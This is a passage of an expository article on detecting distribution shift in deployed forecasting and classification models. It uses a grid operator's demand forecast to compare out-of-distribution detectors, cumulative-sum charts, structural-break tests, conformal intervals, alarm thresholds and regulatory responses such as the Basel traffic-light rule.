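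They also show why no detector of this kind can separate the two groups perfectly. Accuracy changes only when cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, and a detector that has no outcome data cannot locate that region. A month of days between 16 and 29 °C is unusual in the operator's records but harmless, because the formula gives 50 GW for all of them. In their traffic study, Bishi and colleagues found that the size of a shift did not predict the loss of accuracy, and measuring the shift on data normalised as the models normalise them did not improve the prediction.

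### Confidence and disagreement

Confidence worked well in that benchmark as an average over 128 cases. It is much less reliable for a single strange case. Suppose a model estimates the probability that the operator will need reserve power stations as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with s = −2 − T.

At −5 °C, the coldest day on record, the score s is 3 and the predicted probability p is 95%. At −12 °C, s is 10 and p is 99.995%. The model is most confident at −12 °C, where there is no data, because the formula keeps rising as the temperature falls.

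Image classifiers have the same problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of images from categories the models had never learned. The models also gave low confidence to familiar photographs that showed several objects, because more than one label was right.

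Another common method is to measure how much the forecasts of an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same records, disagree. This works only if the models are free to differ outside the data, as in the earlier example of ten neural networks whose forecasts ranged from 70 to 80 GW at −12 °C. Models that share a form may barely differ even when their forecasts are wrong. Ten versions of the operator's formula, each fitted to a different random resample of the records, would typically differ by about 0.1 GW at −12 °C, while the true figure could be 70 or 77 GW. The trees in a random forest also tend to agree, because nearly all of them forecast the average of a similar group of the coldest days. Meyer and Pebesma show that prediction intervals built from the spread of the trees stay the same width however far a new case lies beyond the data.

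### Whether these detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment can fix detectors built on a classifier's confidence or internal features, because neither measures whether a case comes from a different distribution than the training data. Confidence is low when the model assigns similar probabilities to several categories it knows, and feature distance is high when the model's internal features for a case are unusual. A case from a different distribution can still have high confidence and ordinary features.

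Researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance on its internal features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The classifier had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so its features for the two overlapped. For larger models, the researchers trained a second classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to test how well those features could separate them. Even that classifier could not separate them fully, which limits every detector that uses those features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the useful ones differed between collections of unfamiliar images, so nobody could choose them in advance.

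*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that most of the 40 detectors it tested across seven benchmarks did significantly worse when the unfamiliar feature looked unlike the part of the image that the model uses. For example, with a skin-lesion classifier that relies on red lesions, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector was 31.5% higher for red ink marks than for black ones.

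Li and colleagues also reject the usual remedies:

- Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate how unsure the model is about its own parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar cases remain just as possible, and in their experiment detection got worse with more data.
- Training the model to be unsure about a set of strange examples lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images.
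- An extra category for "anything else" worked only when the strange cases in use resembled those in training.
- Larger models improve detection slowly, and the largest they tested still had more than 5% of error that no detector could remove.

The first point contradicts *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, which says that detection requires accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty about its own knowledge. The operator's formula supports Li and colleagues. With thirty years of records instead of three, the resampled versions would differ by only about 0.03 GW at −12 °C, but the records would contain no more evidence about such a day unless one had occurred.

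A more direct approach is to model how common each kind of input is and flag the rare ones, but Li and colleagues show that a better model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar cases perfectly flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, flags only high values and reaches 92%, because the unfamiliar cases tend to be higher than the familiar ones. An operator who worries about cold but not heat can likewise choose a detector that flags only low temperatures.

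Some of the poor results in this field come from faulty tests. Balachandran (2026, *Decodable but Not Detectable*) traced an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents to a benchmark that labelled a category as unfamiliar although the model had trained on it. Removing the category and retraining the model raised the figure to 91.1%. This only partly answers Li and colleagues. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs flagged only one, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the task, not this fault. On 19 clean tests, a classifier trained on examples of the unfamiliar cases separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no ordinary detector matched it.

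Another response is to detect wrong forecasts instead of unfamiliar inputs. People who rely on a forecast mainly need to know whether it is wrong, and a detector tuned for novelty may be poor at identifying that. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised to find unfamiliar cases did worse at finding the model's own mistakes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for evaluating the two tasks together. The area of applicability already targets error in part, since its threshold marks where a known error rate stops being valid.

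The criticism applies less to a model with a few measured inputs than to an image classifier, because the operator's detector uses the temperature itself rather than a learned description that may omit the important detail. But a model with no data on whether offices were open has a similar problem to the classifier that never learned to recognise dogs.

### Why the lockdown passes every input check

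In case A the weather is ordinary and only demand changes. The table shows each check applied to both of the operator's shocks, assuming case B is one very cold day in an ordinary month.

| Check | Case A: lockdown at 10 °C | Case B: −12 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Range, −5 to 30 °C | inside | **alarm** |
| Mahalanobis distance, highest on record 2.25 | 0.25 | **3, alarm** |
| Nearest training day | under 0.1 °C away | **7 °C away, alarm** |
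| Dissimilarity index, usual value 0.01 | about 0.01 | **0.78, alarm** |
| PSI, KS test, MMD or classifier, on 30 days | no change | almost no change |
| Disagreement among refitted formulas | under 0.1 GW | about 0.1 GW |

A better score would not help in case A. Each of these checks is calculated from the inputs, the model or both, and the lockdown changes neither, so the result stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this on credit data. When the researchers changed only which borrowers defaulted, every monitoring figure was identical to the baseline in all ten time windows. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) rates input monitoring as strong on input shifts and unable to detect relation shifts. Nguyen and colleagues exclude relation shifts from what CALD can detect. Buyers can test a detector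 for this limitation with the kind of data used in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), where the relation changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

A model that uses yesterday's demand as an input is a partial exception. On the first day of lockdown, its inputs are still normal. On the second, they include a demand of 47.5 GW and a temperature of 10 °C, a combination far from that of any past day, so a nearest-neighbour check on the pair would raise an alarm. But yesterday's demand is a past outcome, so this is another way of checking the model's errors, and it detects the failure no sooner than checking them directly.

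### Choosing the reference, the batch and the inputs

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes the usual setup as two windows, a reference window of past cases with known outcomes and a detection window of new cases without known outcomes. If the operator uses the full three years as the reference, the detector will raise an alarm every January. Using only past Januaries avoids this but leaves just 93 days of reference data. If the reference is the previous month, the detector misses slow changes and, after a month of shock, treats the shock as normal.

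Batch size depends on how fast cases arrive. A bank with 5,000 applications a day can detect a moderate shift within hours. The operator gets one temperature a day, so a batch of 30 takes a month to fill, and neighbouring days have similar temperatures. If each day's departure from the seasonal average has a correlation of 0.7 with the day before, 30 days carry about as much information as five independent ones. A KS test that treats them as 30 independent days will raise far more false alarms than its 5% level implies. For a daily forecast, checking single cases is therefore more useful.

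Pooling different conditions in one batch can also hide a problem. In the San Diego traffic data of Bishi and colleagues, the error of the pretrained forecaster Chronos-2 was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. A single error figure for the whole weekend would not have shown this difference.

The choice of which inputs to monitor matters most for shocks like the lockdown. Watching only the inputs with the most influence on the forecast keeps false alarms down, but the operator can also watch variables that the model does not use. Phone mobility data would have shown the lockdown, though only at about the same time as the demand figures. The lockdown column would give the quickest warning if staff fill it in as soon as the government announces the order, before the first closed day. This works only for events that already have a column. For other events,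 the operator has to wait for the first forecast errors.

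## Detecting failure from the errors, and widening the prediction intervals

The grid operator's input checks don't measure anything that a lockdown changes, so the operator must detect it from the forecast errors. The error check used so far raises an alarm when one day's error exceeds three standard deviations, or 2.25 GW. It detects the full lockdown after one day but takes about six days to detect the partial closure, which lowers demand by 1.5 GW.

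### Adding up small errors

The three-standard-deviation check is slow on the partial closure because it treats each day separately. The cumulative-sum chart, a tool from factory quality control, adds up the evidence from successive days. Let y(t) be the error on day t, forecast minus demand, divided by the usual standard deviation of 0.75 GW. The operator starts from C(0) = 0 and each day calculates

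C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + y(t) − 0.5).

An alarm follows when C exceeds 5. A second sum, with the sign of the errors reversed, detects demand above the forecast.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains why the formula subtracts 0.5 and resets the total to zero. A plain running total of errors wanders further from zero even when nothing has changed. Subtracting 0.5, called the allowance, pulls the total back down, and the reset discards old evidence that all was well. The best allowance is half the shift the operator most wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. With that choice, no chart with equally rare false alarms detects the target shift sooner on average.

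In case A the first error is ten standard deviations, which raises C to 9.5 and triggers the alarm on the first day. In the partial closure, suppose the first four errors are 1.6, 2.9, 1.1 and 2.5 standard deviations. None exceeds three, but C rises to 1.1, 3.5, 4.1 and then 6.1, which triggers the alarm on day four.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average waiting times for both methods. The table shows the chapter's shifts converted into GW for the operator.

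| Lasting shift in demand | Days to an alarm, three-standard-deviation check | Days to an alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.375 GW | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 GW | 44 | 10 |
| 1.5 GW | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 2.25 GW | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 3.75 GW | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster and large ones slightly more slowly, so quality engineers often run both methods. Together they would give the operator a false alarm every seven to twelve months on average.

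The chart also gives a first estimate of the shift's start and size. The shift probably began on the day after C was last zero. Its size is roughly the allowance plus C divided by the number of days since that zero, here 0.5 + 6.1/4 = 2.0 standard deviations, or 1.5 GW. That figure is a starting point for re-estimating the model.

These waiting times assume that one day's error does not help to predict the next. Bourazas describes a chart that should raise a false alarm every 200 observations but raises one every 38 when neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5. The operator's temperature rule ignores recent demand, so its errors are probably correlated from day to day. The usual remedy is to fit a model to the errors and chart only what the model fails to predict. That also removes part of any lasting shift, just as the model with r = 0.6 corrects part of the lockdown error. With a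 correlation of 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation shrinks to about 0.6 standard deviations after the first day, and the chart takes about four weeks to detect it instead of ten days.

### Tests for structural breaks

Economists call a lasting change in a fitted relation a structural break. Most older tests for such breaks examine a fixed set of past data once. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that anyone who repeats such a test whenever new data arrive will, with probability one, eventually detect a break that never happened. If an operator tests every day, at the 5% level, whether the average error so far is zero, the chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days is 37%.

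Chu and colleagues proposed procedures that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, give the threshold for one of them. With errors in standard deviations, T days of history, t days in total and a lifetime false-alarm limit of α, the alarm comes when

|sum of the errors since monitoring began| > √(t × (ln(t/T) − ln α²)).

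For the operator, T is 1,095 and α is 5%, so the threshold starts at about 81. The lockdown adds ten a day, and the test detects it on day nine. The test takes about 85 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation, against ten for the cumulative-sum chart. The chart is faster because it allows a false alarm every 15 months or so. If a false alarm takes the operator an hour to check, the chart is the better choice. The test's stricter limit on false alarms makes sense where an alarm leads to an expensive action, such as withdrawing a medical device.

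The test also slows down the longer monitoring runs, because the ordinary errors before the break add noise to the sum. In simulations with a history of 200 observations and a shift of 0.8 standard deviations, Otto and Breitung found an average delay of 70 observations when the break came 100 observations into monitoring, and 137 when it came after 1,000. Their own version, which adds up errors backwards from the latest one and tries every possible starting point, cut the delays to 28 and 81. On daily US COVID-19 infections in 2020, it detected the second and third waves 2 to 16 days before the standard version, though two waves are a small test.

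Otto and Breitung's version can also detect failures that ordinary cumulative sums miss because the errors on cold and mild days cancel and the sum stays near zero, as in the earlier example of 1.2 GW per degree. Besides the errors themselves, it adds up each error multiplied by the inputs, so the errors on cold days count for more than those on mild days and no longer cancel.

### Testing for harm instead of change

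A cumulative-sum chart will detect a drop of 0.375 GW after 38 days on average, but the operator may not care about so small a drop. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test of whether the model's average loss has risen by more than a tolerance the user sets in advance. The operator could count a loss of 1 when demand falls outside the 95% interval and 0 otherwise, and set the tolerance at five percentage points.

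1. Calculate an upper bound on the usual loss from held-out data. The operator's intervals missed 5% of 365 days. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the true rate below 12.1% with 97.5% confidence.
2. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound on the average loss since monitoring began. This bound has to be a special kind that holds on all days at once with 97.5% confidence, so that daily checking does no harm.
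3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds 12.1% plus the tolerance, or 17.1%.

If the loss never rises by more than the tolerance, the test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. The drop of 0.375 GW raises the miss rate only to about 8%, so the test treats it as harmless. In experiments on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that shifting the image sideways consistently harmed the classifier, although it looked like the least serious distortion to a human eye. A test on the images alone could not have ranked the distortions by harm.

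This version of the test tracks the average loss over the whole monitoring period, so it can be very slow to raise an alarm. If the lockdown begins after a year of ordinary days, the average miss rate takes more than 50 days of lockdown to pass 17.1%, and the lower bound takes longer. One solution is to start a new test every day and act on the first alarm from any of them. The lifetime guarantee is then replaced by a guarantee that the average time between false alarms is at least 1/δ days, where δ is the false-alarm limit of each test. A δ of 5% guarantees only 20 days, so the operator would need a δ of about 0.2% to match the cumulative-sum chart. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows.

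The loss must also have an upper limit. A miss count has one, but the squared error of an oil price does not, because nobody can say how high the price might go.

### Betting that conditions have changed

Conformal test martingales start from the rank of each new error. Each day the operator calculates p, the share of all errors so far, including today's, that are at least as large as today's. If conditions have not changed, today's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the same data would have been just as probable in any other order. On the first day of lockdown, p is about 1 in 1,000.

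The test then places imaginary bets on p. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a bet on small values that multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p. While conditions stay the same, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair and the running stake is what mathematicians call a martingale. A stake of €1 then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching €100, so an alarm set at €100 limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 1%.

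In case A, p stays close to zero and the stake grows by almost half each day, so it passes €100 on day 12 at the earliest. Prinster and colleagues divide the stake between bets on small values, bets on large values and no bet, so theirs takes longer to pass €100. A bolder bet would detect the lockdown sooner, and they describe their choice as somewhat arbitrary.

An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to any change, harmful or not. Prinster and colleagues give past cases more weight in the ranking when the inputs of those cases resemble the new ones. In a winter with many cold days, the operator would then compare each new error mainly with errors on earlier cold days, and the test would not raise an alarm if the formula still worked. A second martingale tests the inputs alone. If only the errors set off an alarm, the cause is probably a relation shift, as in case A. If both the errors and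 the inputs do, the new inputs are probably too far from the old ones for weighting to help, as when the formula fails during a long spell at −12 °C. An alarm from the inputs alone indicates a shift that the model can handle.

The table gives the average number of cases each method needed to detect a relation shift in three real datasets. The first two columns limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 1%. The last two allow about one false alarm per 20,000 cases.

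| Data | Martingale, lifetime limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, lifetime limit | Martingale, periodic false alarms | Podkopaev and Ramdas, periodic false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale's large advantage under the lifetime limit mostly disappears under the looser rule, and it disappears entirely on the bicycle data. An operator who sees one outcome a day would wait almost four months for 116 cases, so these methods suit models that make many predictions.

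Prinster and colleagues have corrected the guarantee, which earlier versions of the paper stated too broadly. The theorem now requires that each new case not depend on the order of the earlier ones. Daily demand does depend on that order, since it tends to resemble the previous day's demand. The researchers say the correction does not affect their experiments.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

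The operator learns each day's demand the next day, but a bank may wait a year to learn whether a borrower has repaid. In the meantime, some methods estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence. They rely on the model being calibrated, which means that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

Suppose a model predicts whether the operator will need reserve power stations on each of 100 winter days. It predicts yes on 40 days with 90% confidence and no on 60 days with 95% confidence. If it is calibrated, its expected accuracy is

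(40 × 90% + 60 × 95%) / 100 = 93%.

Now a lockdown lowers demand so far that no day needs the reserve. The model is right on the 60 days and wrong on the 40, so its accuracy is 60%. The temperatures have not changed, so the confidence figures are the same and the estimated accuracy is still 93%. A relation shift breaks the calibration that the estimate depends on, and nothing in the unlabelled data shows it. Such estimates can work for an input shift if the calibration still holds for the new inputs.

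Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, also object that users can seldom check calibration and that label-free methods need many cases. They combine a few true outcomes with many guessed ones, which can come from any other model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

error rate against guessed outcomes, on cases without true outcomes + (true error rate − error rate against guessed outcomes, on cases with true outcomes).

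Suppose a bank compares its model's predictions for 10,000 recent loans with guessed outcomes and gets an error rate of 7%. On 200 loans with known outcomes, the error rate is 8% against the guesses but 30% against the true outcomes. The corrected estimate is 7 + (30 − 8) = 29%. The correction removes the bias of the guesses, however bad they are, so the limit on false alarms needs no assumption about their quality. Good guesses make the estimate more precise. After a relation shift, the guesses usually follow the old relation, so most of the information comes from the 200 true outcomes.

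The cases used to measure a model's errors must be a random sample of current cases, which the first outcomes to arrive are not. For example, the earliest loan defaults come from the borrowers who got into trouble fastest. A hospital could avoid this bias by having clinicians review fifty randomly chosen records a week, which would also shorten the wait for outcomes.

### Building intervals from past errors

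Once the errors have grown, the stated intervals are too narrow as well. Conformal prediction builds them from past errors instead of assuming a bell curve. The operator sorts the 365 errors of the held-out year from smallest to largest by absolute size, takes the 348th, about 1.5 GW, and sets the interval to the forecast plus or minus that amount. If the next error and the past ones are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 366 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 348th past error is therefore at least 348/366, or just over 95%. This holds for any forecasting model. A poor model has larger past errors and so gets wider intervals.

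A lockdown breaks exchangeability because the large errors all come at the end. On the first day, the error of 7.5 GW is five times the half-width of the interval. If the operator adds each new error to the sorted list, the intervals widen slowly. The list must contain 19 lockdown errors before its 95% point reaches any of them, and after 60 days of lockdown the interval would contain only about two thirds of the outcomes.

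### Adjusting the interval after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, speed this up by changing the miss rate that the interval aims for. Let α be the target, here 5%, and α(t) the rate used on day t. After each outcome the method updates it:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.02, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, which widens the next interval. A hit raises α(t) by only 0.001. The table shows the method applied to case A, at a steady 10 °C.

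| Day of lockdown | α(t) | 95% interval | Demand of about 47.5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 53.5 to 56.5 GW | outside |
| 2 | 0.031 | 53.3 to 56.7 GW | outside |
| 3 | 0.012 | 52.9 to 57.1 GW | outside |
| 4 to 10 | −0.007 to −0.001 | infinite | inside |
| 11 | 0 | about 46.3 to 63.7 GW | inside |

Three misses in a row push α(t), the target miss rate, below zero, and the method then makes the interval infinite. An infinite interval cannot miss, so α(t) rises by 0.001 a day. On day 11, the interval becomes finite again and extends to the largest error in the list, which by then includes the errors from ten days of lockdown.

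An interval that allows any demand at all cannot help the operator decide how many power stations to run, but it correctly shows that the model's recent errors no longer support a finite range at the 95% level. The operator should treat it as an alarm and stop relying on the forecast until someone has examined the model. Three misses within nine days also produce an infinite interval, and sound intervals would seldom miss that often. Some software replaces an infinite interval with a very wide finite one, which hides the warning. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) notes that this also forfeits the method's guarantee.

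The finite interval on day 11 is also faulty because it is still centred on the wrong forecast of 55 GW. Demand therefore lies near the bottom edge of the 17 GW interval, and the upper half is useless. Widening an interval limits the damage from a level shift but does not correct the forecast.

A smaller step size makes the intervals steadier but slower to react. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With that value, the operator's interval would widen enough to include the lockdown demand after eight or nine misses, without becoming infinite.

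### What the guarantee covers

Gibbs and Candès proved that, whatever happens to the data, the share of misses over T days differs from the target by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ),

where α(1) is the starting rate. With the operator's values this is 48.5/T. After one year the miss rate could be up to 13 percentage points above the 5% target, and the bound shrinks to one point only after 4,850 days, or about 13 years. With γ = 0.005 that would take 52 years. Actual miss rates are usually much closer to the target, but the theorem promises no more than this.

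The guarantee applies to average coverage over a long period, not to any particular day. A forecaster who issued an infinite interval on 19 days out of 20 and an empty one on the twentieth would meet the 95% target exactly. No method of this kind can guarantee coverage on the day of a shock, because the interval has to be ready before the outcome arrives. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) notes that an unanticipated shift can make the interval miss with a probability close to one. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that, without assumptions about the data, only infinite intervals would achieve coverage at each separate time.

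Averaging coverage over a long period can make a method look better in a crisis than it was. Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive conformal intervals on stock market volatility, including that of the US mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The coverage of fixed conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target, while that of the adaptive ones stayed close to it. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, about two years, so a bad week at the start of the crisis would barely change the average.

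### Later methods and the pandemic test

Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid most infinite intervals by adjusting the width directly. If q(t) is the distance from the forecast to the edge of the interval, then

q(t+1) = q(t) + η × (err(t) − α).

They usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent error. After the first day of lockdown, η is therefore 0.75 GW. Each miss then widens the operator's interval by about 0.7 GW on each side, and it takes nine misses to reach 7.5 GW. With η at half the largest error, it takes two. In their tests on Amazon's share price, both methods came close to the target coverage with a large step size, but the method of Gibbs and Candès did so by frequently issuing infinite intervals.

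Adjusting the width directly works only if errors stay below some limit, though the limit need not be known. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) shows that updates of this type need that condition. If errors grew by 10 GW every day, for example, an interval that widened by 1 GW a day would never catch up. Angelopoulos and colleagues remove the condition by adding a correction that is based on the total of past misses and becomes very large when misses accumulate.

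They also added a second model that forecasts the errors of the first. They tested the full method on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, starting from the ensemble of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. During one ten-week stretch of the 2020–21 winter wave, the ensemble's 80% intervals contained the outcome twice and the adjusted intervals seven times. The second model learned from the errors in all 50 states. Most states went through the wave at about the same time, and the ensemble underestimated deaths in many of them.

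Coverage of 70% is still below the target, and ten weeks of one wave are little more than a single event. The researchers also designed the method and chose its settings after the pandemic, so the result is weaker evidence than a forecast made at the time. They warn that a second model can make intervals worse when the errors have no pattern to find. They also set separate limits for errors above and below the forecast, which would help the operator because only the lower edge of the interval would have to move in a lockdown.

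Research in 2026 has concentrated on recovering faster without widening every interval. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) simulated a series with an abrupt change. Ordinary conformal intervals recovered slowly and contained too few outcomes. The method of Gibbs and Candès restored coverage mainly by widening all its intervals. A localised method, which relies more on past errors from similar conditions, restored coverage with substantially narrower intervals. The evidence so far comes from a simulated series, and in the first days of a first lockdown the localised method would have no similar past conditions to draw on.

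*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) combines prediction intervals with change detection. Its method adds up the gap between actual and intended coverage, much as the cumulative-sum chart adds up errors, and declares a change when the total passes a threshold. If an operator responds by discarding all errors from before the lockdown, the remaining errors describe current conditions, but there are few of them. The conformal guarantee needs at least 19 errors for a finite 95% interval, so for almost three weeks the operator would have to accept lower coverage or use another method.

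## Warning decision-makers and deciding when to stop using a model

When a detector raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether to call in extra power stations, tell the control room to ignore the forecast, or carry on as usual. The right choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the detector doesn't provide either estimate.

### How many alarms are real

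Suppose a shock that ruins the grid operator's forecasts begins once every five years on average. The detector catches 90% of these shocks on the day and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Five years contain 1,825 days, so the operator can expect 0.9 real alarms and 0.01 × 1,824 = 18.2 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 18.2) = 4.7%,

or about one in twenty. It is easy to mistake the 90% chance of an alarm during a shock for the chance of a shock during an alarm, which is far lower because shocks are so rare.

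A more sensitive detector would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Catching every shock would raise it to 5.2%, whereas cutting false alarms to 0.1% of days while still detecting 90% of shocks would raise it to 33%. The share also depends on how often shocks occur, which can't be determined from short records. If they occur once in ten years instead of once in five, only 2.4% of alarms are real.

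### When acting on an alarm pays

Meteorologists use a simple rule to turn a probability into a decision. Let C be the cost of protecting against an event and L the loss that protection would prevent. Protecting costs C whatever happens, and doing nothing costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of the event. Protecting is therefore cheaper when

p > C/L.

If extra reserves cost €2 million and would prevent a €50 million loss from a shock, the break-even probability is 4%. An alarm with a 4.7% chance of being real is therefore worth acting on, because doing nothing would cost €2.35 million on average. About nineteen in twenty such alarms will be false, but acting on them still saves an average of €0.35 million each. If the reserves would prevent only €40 million of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 5% and acting on the same alarm would lose money on average.

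The rule also shows where to set the threshold. The table gives the expected cost over five years if the operator acts on every alarm, for a detector whose reading follows a bell curve on ordinary days and the same curve, shifted upwards, on the day of a shock. Doing nothing would cost €50 million.

| False alarms, share of ordinary days | Shocks caught | Alarms that are real | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
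| 5% | 98% | 1% | €186 million |
| 1% | 90% | 4.7% | €43 million |
| 0.1% | 70% | 28% | €20 million |
| 0.01% | 46% | 71% | €28 million |

Alarms at the 1% threshold have an average 4.7% chance of being real, which passes the 4% test, but a stricter threshold costs less than half as much. The average combines strong and weak alarms. A reading that only just crosses the 1% threshold has about a 0.4% chance of being real, so the operator loses money by acting on it. The best threshold is the one at which the weakest alarm has a 4% chance of being real. Here that is about three standard deviations, the same as in the operator's error check.

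These costs treat a missed shock as a total loss. In a long lockdown, the detector would probably catch the shock on the second or third day, which strengthens the case for a strict threshold. A sudden blackout leaves no time for later detection. The rule also minimises the average cost, so an operator who could not survive one €50 million loss should act at a probability below 4%.

### Alarm fatigue and graded responses

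The cost-loss rule assumes that staff treat the eleventh alarm like the first. At the 1% setting, there is a 62% chance that the first ten alarms are all false, and people who have answered ten false alarms may stop answering. Within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases, nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts.

A cheap check before any expensive action reduces the problem. Suppose an engineer can investigate each alarm for €10,000 and confirms 90% of the real ones but only 10% of the false ones. At the 1% setting, 31% of the confirmed alarms are real, and the five-year cost drops from €43 million to about €15 million, which is lower than any threshold in the table achieves alone. The gain depends on the engineer using separate evidence, such as a call to the largest factories or news reports, because rereading the same demand meter would repeat its errors.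 The engineer also has to finish investigating before the damage is done.

Each larger step has its own break-even point. Keeping one more power station warm might cost €0.5 million and prevent €20 million of the loss, so it is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 2.5%. Handing the schedule to human planners for a week might cost €5 million and prevent €50 million, so it is worthwhile above 10%. The operator could take the first step on an unconfirmed alarm and wait for confirmation before taking the second.

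### The Basel traffic-light rule

Bank supervisors have used a graded response of this kind since the 1990s. Large banks use value-at-risk models, which estimate the trading loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has banks compare this estimate with their results over the last 250 trading days, about a year. Each day with a loss larger than the estimate is an exception, and a sound model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The number of exceptions puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone and determines the multiplier that the bank applies to the model's estimate to get its capital requirement. The table gives the multipliers in the original 1996 rule and the chance of each zone for two models.

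| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Sound model (1% of days) | Faulty model (2% of days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | under 0.1% | 3% |

A green result is weak evidence that a model is sound, because a model that understates its risk by half still has a 44% chance of getting one. A red result is strong evidence of a fault, and supervisors presume there is one. In the yellow zone, the bank can argue its case.

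In March 2020, markets moved far more than models fitted to calmer years allowed for, and many banks recorded several exceptions within weeks. If a bank went from three exceptions to seven, its multiplier would have risen from 3 to 3.65. That would have added 22% to this part of its capital requirement during a crisis, when supervisors wanted banks to keep trading and lending.

Supervisors mostly kept counting exceptions but reduced their effect on capital requirements. On 30 March the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase by holding less capital against certain other market risks. On 16 April the European Central Bank lowered a separate multiplier, set by its own supervisors, to compensate for the increase. In June the EU changed its law so that supervisors could disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in the model.

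There is a good statistical argument for this relief. The probabilities in the table assume that exceptions are independent, but a crash produces several at once in every bank, so they amount to roughly one event. The traffic-light rule was designed to pick out a bad model among good ones, and it cannot do that when all of them fail together. But a model that understated losses in March 2020 did fail, and the higher multiplier exists to cover such failures. It is also hard to say when an exception is not the model's fault, since a model that adapted faster would have had fewer. Supervisors had to settle these questions during the crisis, but an organisation that writes its own alarm rules can decide beforehand what happens when every model fails at once.

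### Forecasts that their publishers withdrew or should have

The CDC first posted the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined case forecasts on its website on 6 August 2020. The forecasts also appeared in official briefings, and people used them to judge their personal risk. Lopez and colleagues report that the CDC checked the forecasts as outcomes came in, so it had evidence of the poor coverage in November 2020, but it kept publishing the case forecasts for thirteen more months. It stopped only after coverage collapsed again in later surges, and it continued to publish death forecasts, which had held up better.

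If the CDC had set a rule in advance to pause whenever coverage of its state forecasts fell below 50%, the forecasts would have disappeared in November 2020 and probably returned once cases fell and coverage recovered. The public would then have had case forecasts mainly when it needed them least. This is an argument for judging a forecast by its record in surges and withdrawing it altogether if that record is poor, as the CDC eventually did.

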